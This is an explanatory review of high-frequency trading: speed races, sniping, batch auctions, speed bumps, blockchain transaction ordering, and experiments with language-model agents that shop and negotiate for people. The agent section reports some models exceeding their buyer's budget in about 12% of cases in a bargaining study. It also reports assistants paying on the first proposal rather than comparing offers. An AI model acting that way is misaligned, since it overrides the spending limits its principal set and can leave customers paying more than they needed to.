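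Market rules partly determine who uses speed. Many American index funds have a spread of one cent, the smallest the rules allow. When a firm learns from prices in Chicago that such a fund is worth more, it cannot raise the bid without reaching the existing offer, so it has a strong reason to buy at the offer. Shkilko and Sokolov found that, during storms, price impact fell most in the funds whose spreads were most often at this minimum.

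In China, investors generally cannot resell shares on the day they buy them. This makes market-making hard, because a market-maker needs to buy and sell all day without building up a large holding. The exchanges also watch closely for rapid orders and cancellations, and they pay no rebates to firms that post quotes. Guo and colleagues think these rules push fast traders towards accepting quotes rather than posting their own.

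The kind of news a connection carries may also matter. The Stockholm upgrade gave firms quicker access to events on the exchange itself, which helps them manage their quotes. Brogaard and colleagues suggest that it gave little advantage in trading on outside news, such as economic announcements. The co-located firms that did not upgrade increased their share of quote-taking by more than those that did.

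But a faster link between distant markets does not always favour snipers. Rzayev, Ibikunle and Steffen, in *Fast and furious*, studied upgrades that shortened the transmission delay between the Frankfurt and London exchanges. They found that faster transmission improved liquidity and made prices more volatile.

*Price Constraints, Speed Competition, and Liquidity* says that the research linking speed to narrower spreads dates from before traders competed over fractions of a millisecond. This fits the New York study but not the Stockholm upgrade, where the fastest firm was already reacting in about 60 microseconds.

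### Firms earn money from their rank

If speed were valuable mainly because it helped firms trade better, a firm would earn more when it got faster, even if its rivals did too. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues tested this in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2017), using trades by 16 high-frequency firms in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. They measured a firm's speed by how soon it could accept someone else's quote after someone had accepted its own in the same share. The fastest firm's time fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10 over the five years.

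Adjusted for differences in strategy, daily revenue from these shares was about 10,900 kronor for a firm outside the five fastest, 26,300 for a firm in the top five, and 51,000 for the fastest. Once Baron and colleagues accounted for rank, a firm's speed in microseconds made no detectable difference to its revenue. Faster firms won more of the trades but did not reliably earn more per krona traded.

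Firms that are good at building fast systems may be good at other things too, so Baron and colleagues also looked at what happened after the 2012 upgrade in Stockholm and one in March 2011. Three firms moved up the speed ranking and four moved down, and revenue grew more at the firms that moved up. They call this evidence suggestive because it covers only seven firms.

Because rank matters, the gains in Stockholm may not last. A faster connection protects a market-maker from sniping only until the snipers buy it too. The ability to manage a large holding may last longer, since it depends less on beating a particular rival. The evidence covers only four weeks of trading in October 2012, which is too short to show whether either gain lasts.

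Baron and colleagues also collected public accounts from five high-frequency firms, which give a rough idea of what it costs to compete. In 2014, fixed costs, including data links, equipment and technology, were 18% of trading revenue at Virtu, 23% at KCG and 27% at Flow Traders. Trading profits ranged from 27% to 65% of revenue, whereas the 2015 model's entry condition implies that competition would leave none. The accounts come from large, established firms and not from those that built a microwave link and gave up, but they suggest that much of what the winners earn is a transfer from other traders rather than a waste of resources.

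### Large orders and research into companies

Spreads matter less to a pension fund that needs hours to buy a large holding, because its own buying pushes up the price. Sagade, Scharnowski and Westheide, in *Broker colocation and the execution costs of customer and proprietary orders* (2026), studied 11,724 large orders in European shares in May 2013. When trading large amounts for themselves, brokers with co-location paid about 6 basis points less than those without it, or £600 less on a £1 million order, but their customers got no such saving.

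Sagade and colleagues suspect that brokers' algorithms monitor the market less closely when handling customers' orders, or that customers choose unsuitable algorithms and settings. Whatever the reason, customers did not benefit from their agents' speed. Brokers decide whether to co-locate, and the better ones may be more likely to do so, so the study is not a natural experiment.

The evidence does support the distinction between posting and accepting quotes. Without co-location, an order cost nearly 5 basis points more for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share that traded against high-frequency firms accepting quotes. The same increase in the share that traded against firms posting quotes was associated with a cost more than 3 basis points lower.

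Fast trading may also discourage research. Suppose a fund spends months finding out that a company is undervalued and then starts buying its shares. If algorithms detect the buying and push the price up before the fund has finished, the fund earns less from its research and has less reason to do it again. Sagade and colleagues cite several theoretical models of this effect and two empirical studies with findings consistent with it, Weller (2017) and Gider and colleagues (2021).

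A narrower spread would not reveal this harm and could even result from it, because liquidity providers can charge less when they have fewer well-informed customers to guard against. Less research could also make share prices a worse guide to which companies deserve investment. None of the experiments described here measured what companies pay to raise money, so any effect on their cost of finance remains theoretical.

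### How much of the race is waste

Investment in trading speed can benefit investors. Investors in large American companies gained when machines replaced typing clerks, and investors in Stockholm probably gained when market-makers got a better connection. Budish and colleagues claim only that once competing firms are all fast, making all of them faster does nothing for investors.

The closest test of that claim is the rain of 2013 and 2014. By then, any firm could buy prices sent by microwave, so a storm slowed the leading firms together instead of taking away the lead of a few. Trading costs, price impact and volatility did not measurably change. On this evidence, investors in index funds gained nothing measurable from news arriving two milliseconds sooner. The test assumes that rain still interrupted the links as badly as before, but operators may have made them more reliable.

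The recorded benefits are also modest. The 2.0% fall in spreads in Stockholm is about an eighth of the 17% saving that Aquilina and colleagues calculated for a hypothetical London market without sniping. Investors might be able to get both benefits, because market-makers in Stockholm gained mostly from managing their holdings better, and they could still do that under a rule that stopped snipers from reaching their quotes first.

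## Changing the rules: batch auctions, speed bumps and the sale of priority

A market-maker can protect its quotes by buying speed, or the exchange can change its rules so that the market-maker doesn't need to be faster than other traders. The most thorough proposal is the frequent batch auction, which Budish, Cramton and Shim presented with their 2015 model. The exchange would collect orders over a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and execute them together at one price.

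### What happens in an auction

Taiwan's stock exchange held an auction every five seconds until 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) gives an example in which buyers want 20 shares at NT$10.00 and 50 at NT$9.99, while sellers offer 50 shares at NT$10.00 and 50 at NT$10.01. Buyers and sellers can trade only at NT$10.00, so 20 shares change hands at that price. The remaining 30 shares offered at NT$10.00 and the other orders wait for the next auction.

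Suppose the index fund in New Jersey trades in auctions held every 100 milliseconds. One firm is offering a hundred shares at $31.51 when a jump in the futures price makes them worth $31.55. If the news arrives 40 milliseconds after the last auction, everyone has 60 milliseconds to respond before the next one, so the firm cancels its stale offer in time. Snipers gain nothing even if their orders reach the exchange first, because the exchange executes no trades until the interval ends.

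Suppose instead that the news arrives 50 microseconds before the auction. Five fast firms can respond in time, but the owner is 100 microseconds slower, so its offer goes into the auction at the old price. In a continuous market, the first of the five would buy at $31.51 and make $4. In the auction, a firm that bids $31.51 gets nothing if a rival bids $31.52. If all five bid $31.54 for a hundred shares, the auction price is $31.54. The buyers make $1 between them, and the owner loses $1 instead of $4. A bid of $31.55 would eliminate that loss.

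A firm with a 100-microsecond lead can use it only if news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of an interval, which is a thousandth of the time. In the earlier example, with ten price jumps an hour, this would happen about once every 100 hours of trading, whereas in a continuous market the lead helps after every jump. Budish adds that the lead is worthless when the news is a price from an earlier auction, because every trader learns it at the start of an interval. This would apply to futures prices only if the Chicago exchange held auctions too.

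The auction also protects a provider that is only as fast as its rivals, because the provider just has to cancel its quotes before the deadline instead of beating every sniper.

### Waiting, the interval and the last microsecond

With a 100-millisecond interval, an order waits 50 milliseconds on average, half as long as a quick blink. In *Market Lens* (2022), Citadel Securities, a large trading firm with a stake in continuous markets, objects more to the uncertainty than to the wait. A trader cannot see a binding quote and accept it, and does not know whether an order has succeeded until the auction ends. This makes it riskier to buy in one market and sell in another, which is how traders keep related prices in line.

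Citadel Securities also warns that an exchange may have to ration shares in proportion to order size, which would encourage traders to ask for more than they want. Budish's design limits this problem by giving orders left over from earlier auctions priority over new ones at the same price, so the exchange would ration shares only among orders from the same interval.

Researchers have not agreed on how long the interval should be. If it is very short, only one fast firm may reach the auction with fresh news. In the example, that firm could bid $31.51 unopposed and keep the whole $4. *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (Haas, Khapko and Zoican, 2020) finds that more frequent auctions make this outcome more likely. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation by Fricke and Gerig that the best interval for a typical large American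 share is a few seconds. Jagannathan finds that auctions a minute apart make price crashes much less severe. Budish treats the length as an open question.

Firms would still have a reason to race towards the deadline, since the last firm able to act has the latest news, but the reward would be much smaller. As a crude calculation, if a prize of $5 billion a year shrank to a thousandth of its size, $5 million a year would remain. That would hardly have justified Spread's $300 million cable.

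### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

On 23 March 2020, Taiwan replaced its five-second auctions with continuous trading for all shares. The theory predicts that such a change increases sniping, and with it the price impact that liquidity providers suffer. Indriawan and colleagues compared the 100 largest Taiwanese companies with similar South Korean ones. The pandemic reached world markets at about the same time, so they left out February to April and compared the previous winter with the following summer.

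Price impact rose by 36.4%. Providers' earnings after price impact were down 10.9%, and the total cost of trading rose by 5.1%. In the most heavily traded third of companies, price impact rose by 39%. In the least traded third it rose by 33%, but the fall in providers' earnings offset this and trading costs didn't change. Continuous trading did not clearly make prices more accurate either, since only one of the study's four main measures improved.

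Citadel Securities studied the same event and came to the opposite conclusion.

| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison market | South Korea | Hong Kong |
| Periods compared | Three months before and after, without February to April | A full year before and after |
| Trading costs | Up 5.1% | Down by NT$8 to NT$20 per NT$1 million traded |
| Shares on offer | 3.4% fewer at the best prices | More than twice as many across five price levels |
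| Price volatility | Up 5.4% (daily range) | Down 18% (over two minutes) |
| Trading volume | Up 5.8% | Up 15% |

Citadel Securities did not measure trading costs directly. The lower of its two estimates uses two-minute price volatility as a stand-in for the spread, although prices can move for many other reasons in that time. Taiwan's volatility fell by only 5.5%, and the 18% figure comes from adding the 12.5% rise in Hong Kong's volatility. The counts of shares on offer are not comparable either, because the earlier ones cover only the orders that each auction left unfilled.

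Indriawan and colleagues' evidence is better, but it is stronger for price impact than for total cost. Converted into basis points, their adjusted estimates show price impact rising by 1.7 and providers' earnings falling by 1.9, which should leave the total cost slightly lower, not 1.1 higher. The unadjusted averages, with price impact up by 3.8 and earnings down by 2.7, do imply a rise of 1.1, but they don't account for the pandemic.

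The fall in providers' earnings may reflect a drawback of auctions. A market-maker that can trade only once every five seconds has to hold unwanted shares for longer, so it charges more. Auctions every 100 milliseconds would probably have much less of this effect, because market-makers could trade 50 times as often. The exchange also introduced new types of order on the same day, including the immediate-or-cancel orders that suit snipers, according to TWSE's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024). The study therefore measures the combined effect of all these changes.

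A laboratory market experiment by Aldrich and López Vargas supports the same conclusion about sniping. In the experiment, frequent batch auctions produced better liquidity than continuous trading.

### Speed bumps that delay everyone

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange deliberately adds to some or all messages. It is a smaller change than a batch auction, because the exchange keeps its continuous order book. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (Khapko and Zoican, 2019) lists the main examples.

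| Exchange | Start | Who waits | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX (United States) | October 2013 | Everyone | 0.35 ms |
| Aequitas NEO (Canada) | March 2015 | Traders who accept quotes | 3–9 ms |
| TSX Alpha (Canada) | September 2015 | Traders who accept quotes | 1–3 ms |
| Thomson Reuters (United States) | June 2016 | Everyone except those cancelling | 0–3 ms |
| NYSE American (United States) | July 2017 | Everyone | 0.35 ms |
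| Eurex (Germany) | June 2019 | Traders who accept quotes | 1 or 3 ms |

If an exchange delays all traders' messages by the same amount, they reach the order book in the same sequence as before, so a sniper that would have beaten a cancellation by 5 microseconds still does. But the delay protects pegged orders, whose prices the exchange adjusts automatically to follow prices elsewhere. The exchange makes this adjustment without the delay, so it finishes before a sniper's order arrives.

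*Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) cites a finding by Hu that spreads fell by about 3% when IEX became a full stock exchange in 2016. But IEX had been delaying orders since 2013, so the finding measures the effect of the change in its legal status rather than the effect of introducing the delay.

The New York Stock Exchange soon planned the same delay for one of its smaller markets, NYSE American, and Markets Media's *Exchange Speed Bumps* (2017) quoted an analyst who expected others to follow. From 24 July 2017, NYSE American delayed incoming orders by 350 microseconds and outgoing data by another 350. A 2024 study by Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam, cited in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026), found that spreads widened and liquidity fell afterwards.

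This result makes sense because speed helps market-makers as well as snipers. An equal delay for both did not improve a market-maker's chances of cancelling an ordinary quote in time. It did delay the news of the market-maker's own trades and its response to them, which left it exposed to price changes for an extra 700 microseconds. NYSE American's delay in effect did the opposite of the Stockholm upgrade, by slowing market-makers down. In an earlier model, from *High Frequency Market Making* (Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam, 2017), a market-maker supplies more liquidity as it gets faster.

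Ibikunle and colleagues' estimates support this explanation. In shares listed on NYSE American, high-frequency firms' share of trading through posted quotes fell by 4.6%, while their share through accepting quotes fell by 2.8%. The estimates come from a machine-learning model that infers fast trading from public data, and they cover only a short period around the change. Markets Media put the exchange's share of the quotes displayed in American markets at 0.2%, so a market-maker that disliked the delay could easily post its quotes elsewhere. The evidence counts against slowing everyone equally, but it has little bearing on batch auctions, which do give providers time to cancel.

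### Speed bumps that delay only takers

Other exchanges delay only orders that accept a quote. When an offer goes stale on Eurex, the German derivatives exchange, a sniper's order waits 1 or 3 milliseconds while the owner's cancellation goes straight through. Baldauf and Mollner (2019), in *Asymmetric speed bumps*, argue for this approach, although they accept that most studies associate faster markets with narrower spreads. The selective delay lets market-makers keep the benefits of speed while denying snipers the chance to exploit it.

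Le Moign studied Eurex's 3-millisecond delay on options to buy or sell French shares. The spread between bids and offers narrowed by 15.9%, but the spread investors actually paid fell by only 0.6%, and trading volume fell by 5.1%. Among options that trade on both Eurex and its rival Euronext, spreads fell by 8.5% on Eurex and by 7.2% on Euronext, which had no delay.

Le Moign suggests that traders who moved from Eurex increased competition on Euronext, but something else may have improved both markets. The delay's effect should have been clearest in options that traded only on Eurex, but their spreads did not change. The evidence that the delay reduced fast trading on Eurex is therefore stronger than the evidence that it saved investors money.

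A delay on takers can also hurt investors, because the exchange can't distinguish investors from snipers. Suppose a fund wants 3,000 shares and sends an order for 1,000 to each of three exchanges, the third of which has a speed bump. The first two orders trade at once. Market-makers on the third exchange see those trades and withdraw their offers while the fund's last order is still delayed. This happened on TSX Alpha in Canada, which imposes a random delay but exempts traders who pay an extra fee and post large enough orders. Chen and colleagues found that spreads widened by 0.6 basis points after the delay began. Anderson and colleagues studied the same event and found no effect on the wider market.

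A one-sided delay doesn't end the race either. If the owner of a quote is too slow to cancel within 3 milliseconds, the first sniper through the delay still wins. In Khapko and Zoican's laboratory market, a delay on takers reduced spending on speed by about 20%, while an equal delay for everyone had no effect. The results might be worse on real exchanges. *A Model of Strategic High-Frequency Trading and For-Profit Exchanges with Intentional Delays* (Aoyagi, 2021) shows in theory that a longer delay can make traders want more speed.

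### What regulators have allowed

American regulators have left the choice of design mostly to exchanges, subject to approval. The Securities and Exchange Commission accepted IEX's equal delay in June 2016 and then NYSE American's. In 2020 it rejected a plan by the exchange company Cboe to delay only takers on its EDGA exchange. In March 2021 it allowed Cboe to hold batch auctions on another small exchange, BYX. These were to run alongside the continuous order book, where snipers can still race.

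European markets have gone further with delays. Eurex introduced its speed bump as a temporary experiment and by February 2022 had extended it to all its options on shares and indexes. Periodic auctions also operate in Europe, where they compete with continuous markets. According to Adadurov and colleagues, established exchanges had not adopted frequent batch auctions as their main design as of October 2026.

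### Why exchanges don't end the race

Citadel Securities points out that nearly all modern markets trade continuously, which might suggest that traders prefer it. In Budish, Lee and Shim's model of competition between exchanges, exchanges keep continuous trading because they profit from selling speed, most of which would be worthless under frequent batch auctions. An American exchange earns only about $1 each from the buyer and seller of 10,000 shares, while the American share exchanges together earn more than $1 billion a year from selling fast data and connections.

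The model implies that a new exchange could succeed with auctions even if it started with no traders. American brokers search every exchange for the best price, so if one exchange adopted auctions and its spreads narrowed, orders would go there at once. The exchange could then charge a trading fee and still offer investors a better deal.

Once rivals copy the first exchange and several hold auctions, competition drives their trading fees down to nothing, and none of them can sell speed any more. An exchange that foresees this may prefer not to start. The exchanges are in a prisoner's dilemma of their own, and they cooperate by leaving the rules alone, at investors' expense. Budish concludes that a legal requirement would certainly work, but that a smaller "push" might be enough if it made it profitable for an exchange to adopt auctions first.

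The Taiwanese evidence suggests another motive. Trading volume rose after the switch, and Indriawan and colleagues think sniping probably produced much of the increase. An exchange that charges for each trade earns money from snipers' trades too. Taiwan's exchange said it made the change for efficiency and transparency, and nothing shows that it did so to raise volume.

Neither motive proves that batch auctions would be better for investors. Jagannathan calls for careful experiments in real markets to find out why batch auctions have not caught on and what academic researchers may be missing.

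### Paying to be first in a block

Markets on blockchains divide time into intervals but still handle orders one by one. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain. Ethereum, one of the largest, adds a new block of transactions about every 12 seconds. Some of its markets are pools of two currencies, and a formula sets the price from the amount of each in the pool. The price changes only when someone trades, and the people who supply the currencies have no quote to cancel, so the price can stay stale for a whole block while prices move on faster exchanges such as Binance.

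Everyone has up to 12 seconds to respond, so a lead of a few microseconds hardly matters. But the network executes the transactions in a block in sequence, and the first to reach a pool with an outdated price takes the profit. Automated traders therefore offer higher fees to go first. Qin and colleagues, whom Adadurov and colleagues cite, measured $540 million of profit over 32 months from controlling the order of transactions, including $277 million from arbitrage on decentralised exchanges. Processing transactions at intervals was not enough to protect liquidity providers, because the network did not also execute competing orders at a single price.

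More frequent blocks shrink the price gap that each arbitrage trade exploits, but they also increase the number of trades. Adadurov and colleagues calculate from prices in the summer of 2026 that updating every second instead of every 12 seconds would cut the expected price change between updates by 84.5%. In their earlier simulations, one-second intervals raised the number of arbitrage trades between Ethereum and centralised exchanges by 535%.

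Some networks now sell a time advantage. In 2025, Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, began auctioning an "express lane" one minute at a time. The winner's transactions go through without delay, while everyone else's wait 200 milliseconds. A shorter cable can't make up 200 milliseconds, so firms have less reason to build one.

Whether this helps investors depends on who gets the money. In the worked example, snipers can make 90p an hour. If the exchange auctioned the right to go first, competing firms would bid up to 90p for it. They would no longer spend that money on towers and chips, so the auction would remove most of the waste. But the provider would still lose money on its stale quotes, and investors would still pay a half-spread of 1p. The 90p would go to whoever sold the priority. American exchanges' fees for speed already work partly this way, but the exchanges sell to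 every firm that pays, so the firms still have to race one another.

If the exchange instead passed the 90p to the provider, the auction income would cover the provider's losses. Competition could then push the spread towards zero, as a batch auction would. Some designs for blockchain markets attempt this. Adadurov and colleagues describe one that auctions the right to manage a pool and another that auctions the arbitrage opportunity. Both return the proceeds to liquidity providers.

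### One set of rules for every racer

Each of these remedies relied on one body that could set the rules for everyone in the race. Taiwan's exchange changed its rules for every trader on the same morning. Eurex decides when its own computers process a sniper's order, and a blockchain's software determines the sequence of transactions for all its users. Firms didn't have to trust their rivals to stop buying speed, because any firm that kept trading in the same place had to follow the new rules.

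A firm could still trade elsewhere. Le Moign found signs that high-frequency traders moved from Eurex to Euronext after the delay began, and market-makers could easily leave NYSE American. Each exchange controls only its own order book, so a rule would cover the whole American share market only if the regulator imposed it or if incentives changed so that the exchanges adopted it one after another.

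## Experiments with AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate for people

A stock exchange gives the trade to the trader whose message reaches its matching engine first. Most other markets have no such rule. A customer who asks three restaurants for a price can wait for all three answers and take the best, so a restaurant gains little by replying a second before its rivals. Researchers have begun to test whether replying first still brings little advantage when AI agents ask for the prices, give them and choose between them.

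### Microsoft's simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, a team mostly from Microsoft, built a simulated market for agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Each customer has an assistant agent and each business has a service agent. The assistant searches for businesses and sends them questions. A service agent can reply with text or with an order proposal, which lists items and prices. The assistant accepts a proposal by paying.

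The customers and businesses are invented, and the businesses are Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. A typical customer wants crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The researchers told each assistant to meet all its customer's requirements at the lowest price. They valued a purchase that met all the requirements at twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase at zero. If the flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who pays $10 for them gains $12 at a suitable restaurant but loses $10 at one without live music.

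Some of these agents served their customers well under good conditions. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible score when the researchers gave each assistant the three businesses that best matched its request.

The team then tested whether order affects the assistant's choice. When they listed three identical businesses in different positions in the search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among the positions almost evenly. The order in which proposals arrived had a much larger effect. The first proposal won 60% to 100% of the time, while the second and third often won only 0% to 7% of the time. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1 with contractors, where first proposals won 60% of the time and third proposals 13.3%.

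The exact percentages are uncertain because the samples were probably small. The researchers ran each experiment five times, and 60% and 13.3% would match nine and two purchases out of 15. But every model they tested favoured the first proposal, and they put the usual advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold. They warn that businesses could earn more by replying faster than by improving what they sell, which could start an arms race in response speed.

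### Why the first proposal wins

The reward for speed in this market comes from how the assistant chooses. The market's rules allow an assistant to collect proposals for ten minutes and then compare them. A business would gain nothing by replying first to such an assistant, and the customer would benefit even if every other customer's assistant stayed impatient. Patience doesn't give an investor on a share exchange the same protection, because the exchange still lets the first sniper trade at a stale quote and the investor still pays the wider spread.

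The experiment does not establish how much customers lose when an assistant accepts the first proposal it receives. If three proposals are equally good, taking the first loses nothing and saves time. The businesses in the listing test were identical, and Bansal and colleagues mention no differences between those in the arrival test. The result may therefore show how assistants choose between equal offers, not that they turn down better ones. Still, an assistant that pays as soon as one proposal arrives could miss a better one that comes later.

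Another of their experiments suggests that customers can lose a lot this way. When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists lead assistants to contact unsuitable businesses, some of which reply early and get the order. They did not test this explanation separately.

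Assistants that take the first acceptable offer could also raise prices. Suppose a meal costs a restaurant $10 to provide and assistants will accept any price up to $20. If assistants compare offers, restaurants will undercut one another until the price is close to $10. If assistants take the first offer, the fastest restaurant can charge $19 and still win, and a slower one cannot win the order back by charging $12. The $9 profit on each meal then rewards speed at customers' expense, much like the profit from sniping. Unlike the profit from sniping, it shrinks as soon as some customers' assistants start to wait for other offers.

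### Whether newer models do the same

The models in the Microsoft experiment date from 2025 or earlier. In a later check, *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) asked 28 language models to book hotel rooms in New York. Each task showed two or three real hotels with their prices, ratings and other details. Kireyev presented every task twice, changing the order of the hotels the second time, to distinguish a preference for a hotel from a preference for a position in the list.

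Five small models that anyone can download picked the earlier option 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose at least partly based on the hotels themselves, although several still tended to pick earlier or later options. More capable models generally chose more consistently.

This is encouraging, but Kireyev's models saw all the hotels at once. In the Microsoft experiment, three of the leading models also handled a list well but then favoured whichever proposal arrived first. A model could therefore pass the hotel test and still buy too soon when offers arrive one by one. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how sellers' marketing influences AI shoppers, also reports that a strong bias towards the first options persists in lists.

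Not all language models rush to trade. In the simulated auctions of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), buyers and sellers post offers and can accept one another's. The larger Gemini agents accepted offers when the gap between the bid and the asking price was still about $0.50 on average, while the larger GPT agents mostly waited until the gap had almost closed. Waiting has risks too, because a trader may miss a profitable trade.

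Instructions may also matter. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports an experiment in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models in a simulated shop. The agents were less likely to find the lowest unit price when they had a vague instruction and had to pay an artificial cost to inspect each product. An agent that stops looking because looking has a cost may also stop waiting if waiting has a cost. Telling it how long to wait would be a simple remedy, but none of these experiments tested such an instruction.

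### When a faster answer beats a better one

An agent that has to read and reason takes much longer to respond than a trading chip. A smaller model responds faster but usually has worse judgement. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in simulated trading and in the fighting game Street Fighter. They used versions of the model Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They also compressed the models by storing these numbers less precisely, which makes a model faster but, if taken too far, worsens its answers.

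The trading test used prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares from 5 August 2024. Each agent started with $10,000. When the gap between buying and selling prices exceeded 2%, every agent received the same information and decided whether to trade. The simulation then gave better prices to agents that answered sooner.

| Model and compression | Response time | Gain or loss in the day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 16-bit (least compressed) | 1,302 ms | +17.2% |
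| 14 billion, 8-bit | 801 ms | +23.1% |
| 14 billion, a fifth of layers at 4-bit and the rest at 8-bit | 713 ms | +26.5% |
| 14 billion, two-fifths of layers at 4-bit and the rest at 8-bit | 623 ms | +12.9% |
| 7 billion, 16-bit | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7 billion, 8-bit | 394 ms | −12.9% |

The larger model made a profit, while the smaller one lost money despite answering sooner. Speeding up the smaller model only increased its losses, because it made bad trades faster. The larger model gained from answering faster as long as compression did little harm to its judgement, but it made no profit with more than half its layers at 4-bit.

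Street Fighter rewarded speed more. A 3-billion-parameter model that responded in 195 milliseconds earned the highest rating, ahead of a 7-billion-parameter one that took 354 milliseconds. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, responded in 142 milliseconds and did worse than both. A character can act only about once every 200 milliseconds, so the smallest model gained nothing from its extra speed, and its poorer judgement still counted against it. This limit works somewhat like the interval in a batch auction, in which arriving early brings no advantage.

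In these tests, a smaller model won when the decisions were easy and each delay did harm, and a larger one won when a wrong decision lost money. This trade-off would restrain a race between AI delegates as long as greater speed means worse judgement, because an agent that hurries too much harms its own principal. But a faster chip can run the same model in less time with no loss of accuracy, so rivals with equally good models would still have a reason to buy one, which is to act before the others.

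The size of the profits is weak evidence about real markets, because Kang and colleagues built the reward for speed into the simulation and used only two stocks on one day. The agents' response times are more informative. The best trading agent took 713 milliseconds, more than eight million times as long as the fastest trading chip, so it would have no chance of sniping a quote after a change in futures prices. It might compete over news that someone has to interpret, such as the president's posts. Compressing the 14-billion-parameter model cut its response time from 801 to 713 milliseconds. That saving of 88 milliseconds is more than the 50-millisecond lead that Truth API sells over people checking the app.

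### Better bargaining without faster replies

A more capable agent can also get a better deal when speed doesn't matter. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a buyer's agent and a seller's agent took turns making offers for up to 30 rounds. The researchers collected 100 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. They gave both agents the retail price, but gave only the seller's agent the wholesale cost.

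Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and compared outcomes when one side switched to a weaker model. Buyers with weaker agents paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with weaker agents received 7% to 14% less. If two strong agents would have agreed on $20,000 for a car, a weaker agent would cost the buyer up to about $400 or the seller between $1,400 and $2,800. The comparison covers 39 products that every pair of agents traded. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect the most expensive items.

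When two agents bargain over a price, one principal's gain is the other's loss. Each side therefore has a reason to pay for a better agent, but if both do, much of the advantage may cancel out. This partly resembles the trading race, with ability in place of speed, but a better agent is useful even against an equally good opponent. For example, Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weaker models, exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

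Buyers' agents in this study also tended to settle early when they had large budgets. Many accepted the seller's price as soon as they could afford it, and the average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller than with the budget that produced the toughest bargaining. This resembles taking the first acceptable proposal, but here the seller gained from its opening price rather than from replying quickly.

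According to TechWyse's *Anthropic’s Project Deal Ran AI Agents as Buyers and Sellers*, agents running on Anthropic's Claude models traded real goods on behalf of employees at the company's San Francisco office for a week in December 2025, and the stronger models won every time. This result agrees with the simulations but is weaker evidence, because TechWyse is a marketing agency reporting on Anthropic's experiment.

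### Many negotiations at once

An agent can also copy itself and negotiate with many sellers at the same time. *Parallelism or Concession?* (Xu and Zhu, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show when this stops being worthwhile. In the model, a buyer has promised to deliver an item to a customer and has time for only one round of negotiations. It chooses how many sellers to approach and the highest price it will pay. It loses money if no seller accepts, and it pays for each negotiation and for backing out of any agreement it does not need.

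An extra negotiation helps only if that seller accepts and all the others refuse. Let q be the probability that any one seller accepts, and suppose that the buyer is already negotiating with m sellers. The expected benefit of approaching one more is:

(profit on the order + loss avoided) × q × (1 − q)^m

The last factor shrinks with every seller added. In Xu and Zhu's main example, put into dollars, sellers would accept $100 on average and the completed order is worth $140. Failing to deliver costs $20, each negotiation costs $1 and each surplus agreement costs $5. The buyer's best plan is to approach 13 of the 20 sellers and offer at most about $65. Each seller then has a 16% chance of accepting, and the buyer has a 90% chance of finding at least one who does.

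At that price, a completed order brings a profit of about $75 and avoids the $20 loss, so success is worth about $95. The first negotiation adds 16% of this, or about $15. The thirteenth adds $1.87 and costs $1.71, including the risk of a surplus agreement. The fourteenth would add $1.57 and cost $1.72, so the buyer stops at 13.

Parallel negotiation also lets the buyer hold out for a lower price. With only one negotiation, the best limit would be about $104, because the buyer would lose so much by failing to agree. With 13, the buyer can be refused by most sellers and still make a purchase. Some of the buyer's gain comes from finding the cheapest seller, which is useful to everyone, and some comes from paying that seller less.

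The limit on negotiations depends on the sellers being different. In a related example, Xu and Zhu let the prices that sellers will accept rise and fall together. When the link was strong, the best number of negotiations dropped from 14 to 4, because one refusal then makes further refusals likely. They also note that if the buyer had time to try again after a failure, approaching sellers in turn would be at least as good. Negotiating with many sellers at once is therefore better only when a deadline prevents the buyer from trying again.

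A trading firm has no such stopping point, because even the smallest lead over its rivals wins the whole race. Xu and Zhu's buyer has no rival for the same item, so it can stop when the next negotiation would cost more than it is worth. But thirteen sellers still spend time on an order that at most one of them will fill, and if every buyer did the same, sellers would face more than ten conversations for each sale. Xu and Zhu recommend limits on how often agents may contact sellers. Their results come from equations and numerical tests, without any language models, so they describe what a well-designed buyer should do rather than what current agents do.

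### High-frequency negotiation

In September 2025, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind forecast "high-frequency negotiation", ever-faster bargaining between assistants that combines several of these advantages. They think it could become as important to future societies as high-frequency trading is today. Because agents can interact far more often than people, a small advantage in each deal could add up to a large one. People with better models and more computing power would gain most, and the digital divide could widen.

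They also suggest a more favourable interpretation, in which the extra computing power and energy go towards finding agreements that suit everyone better. In one of their examples, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation. One lets the other have it in return for payment, which it can spend on something its user cares about more.

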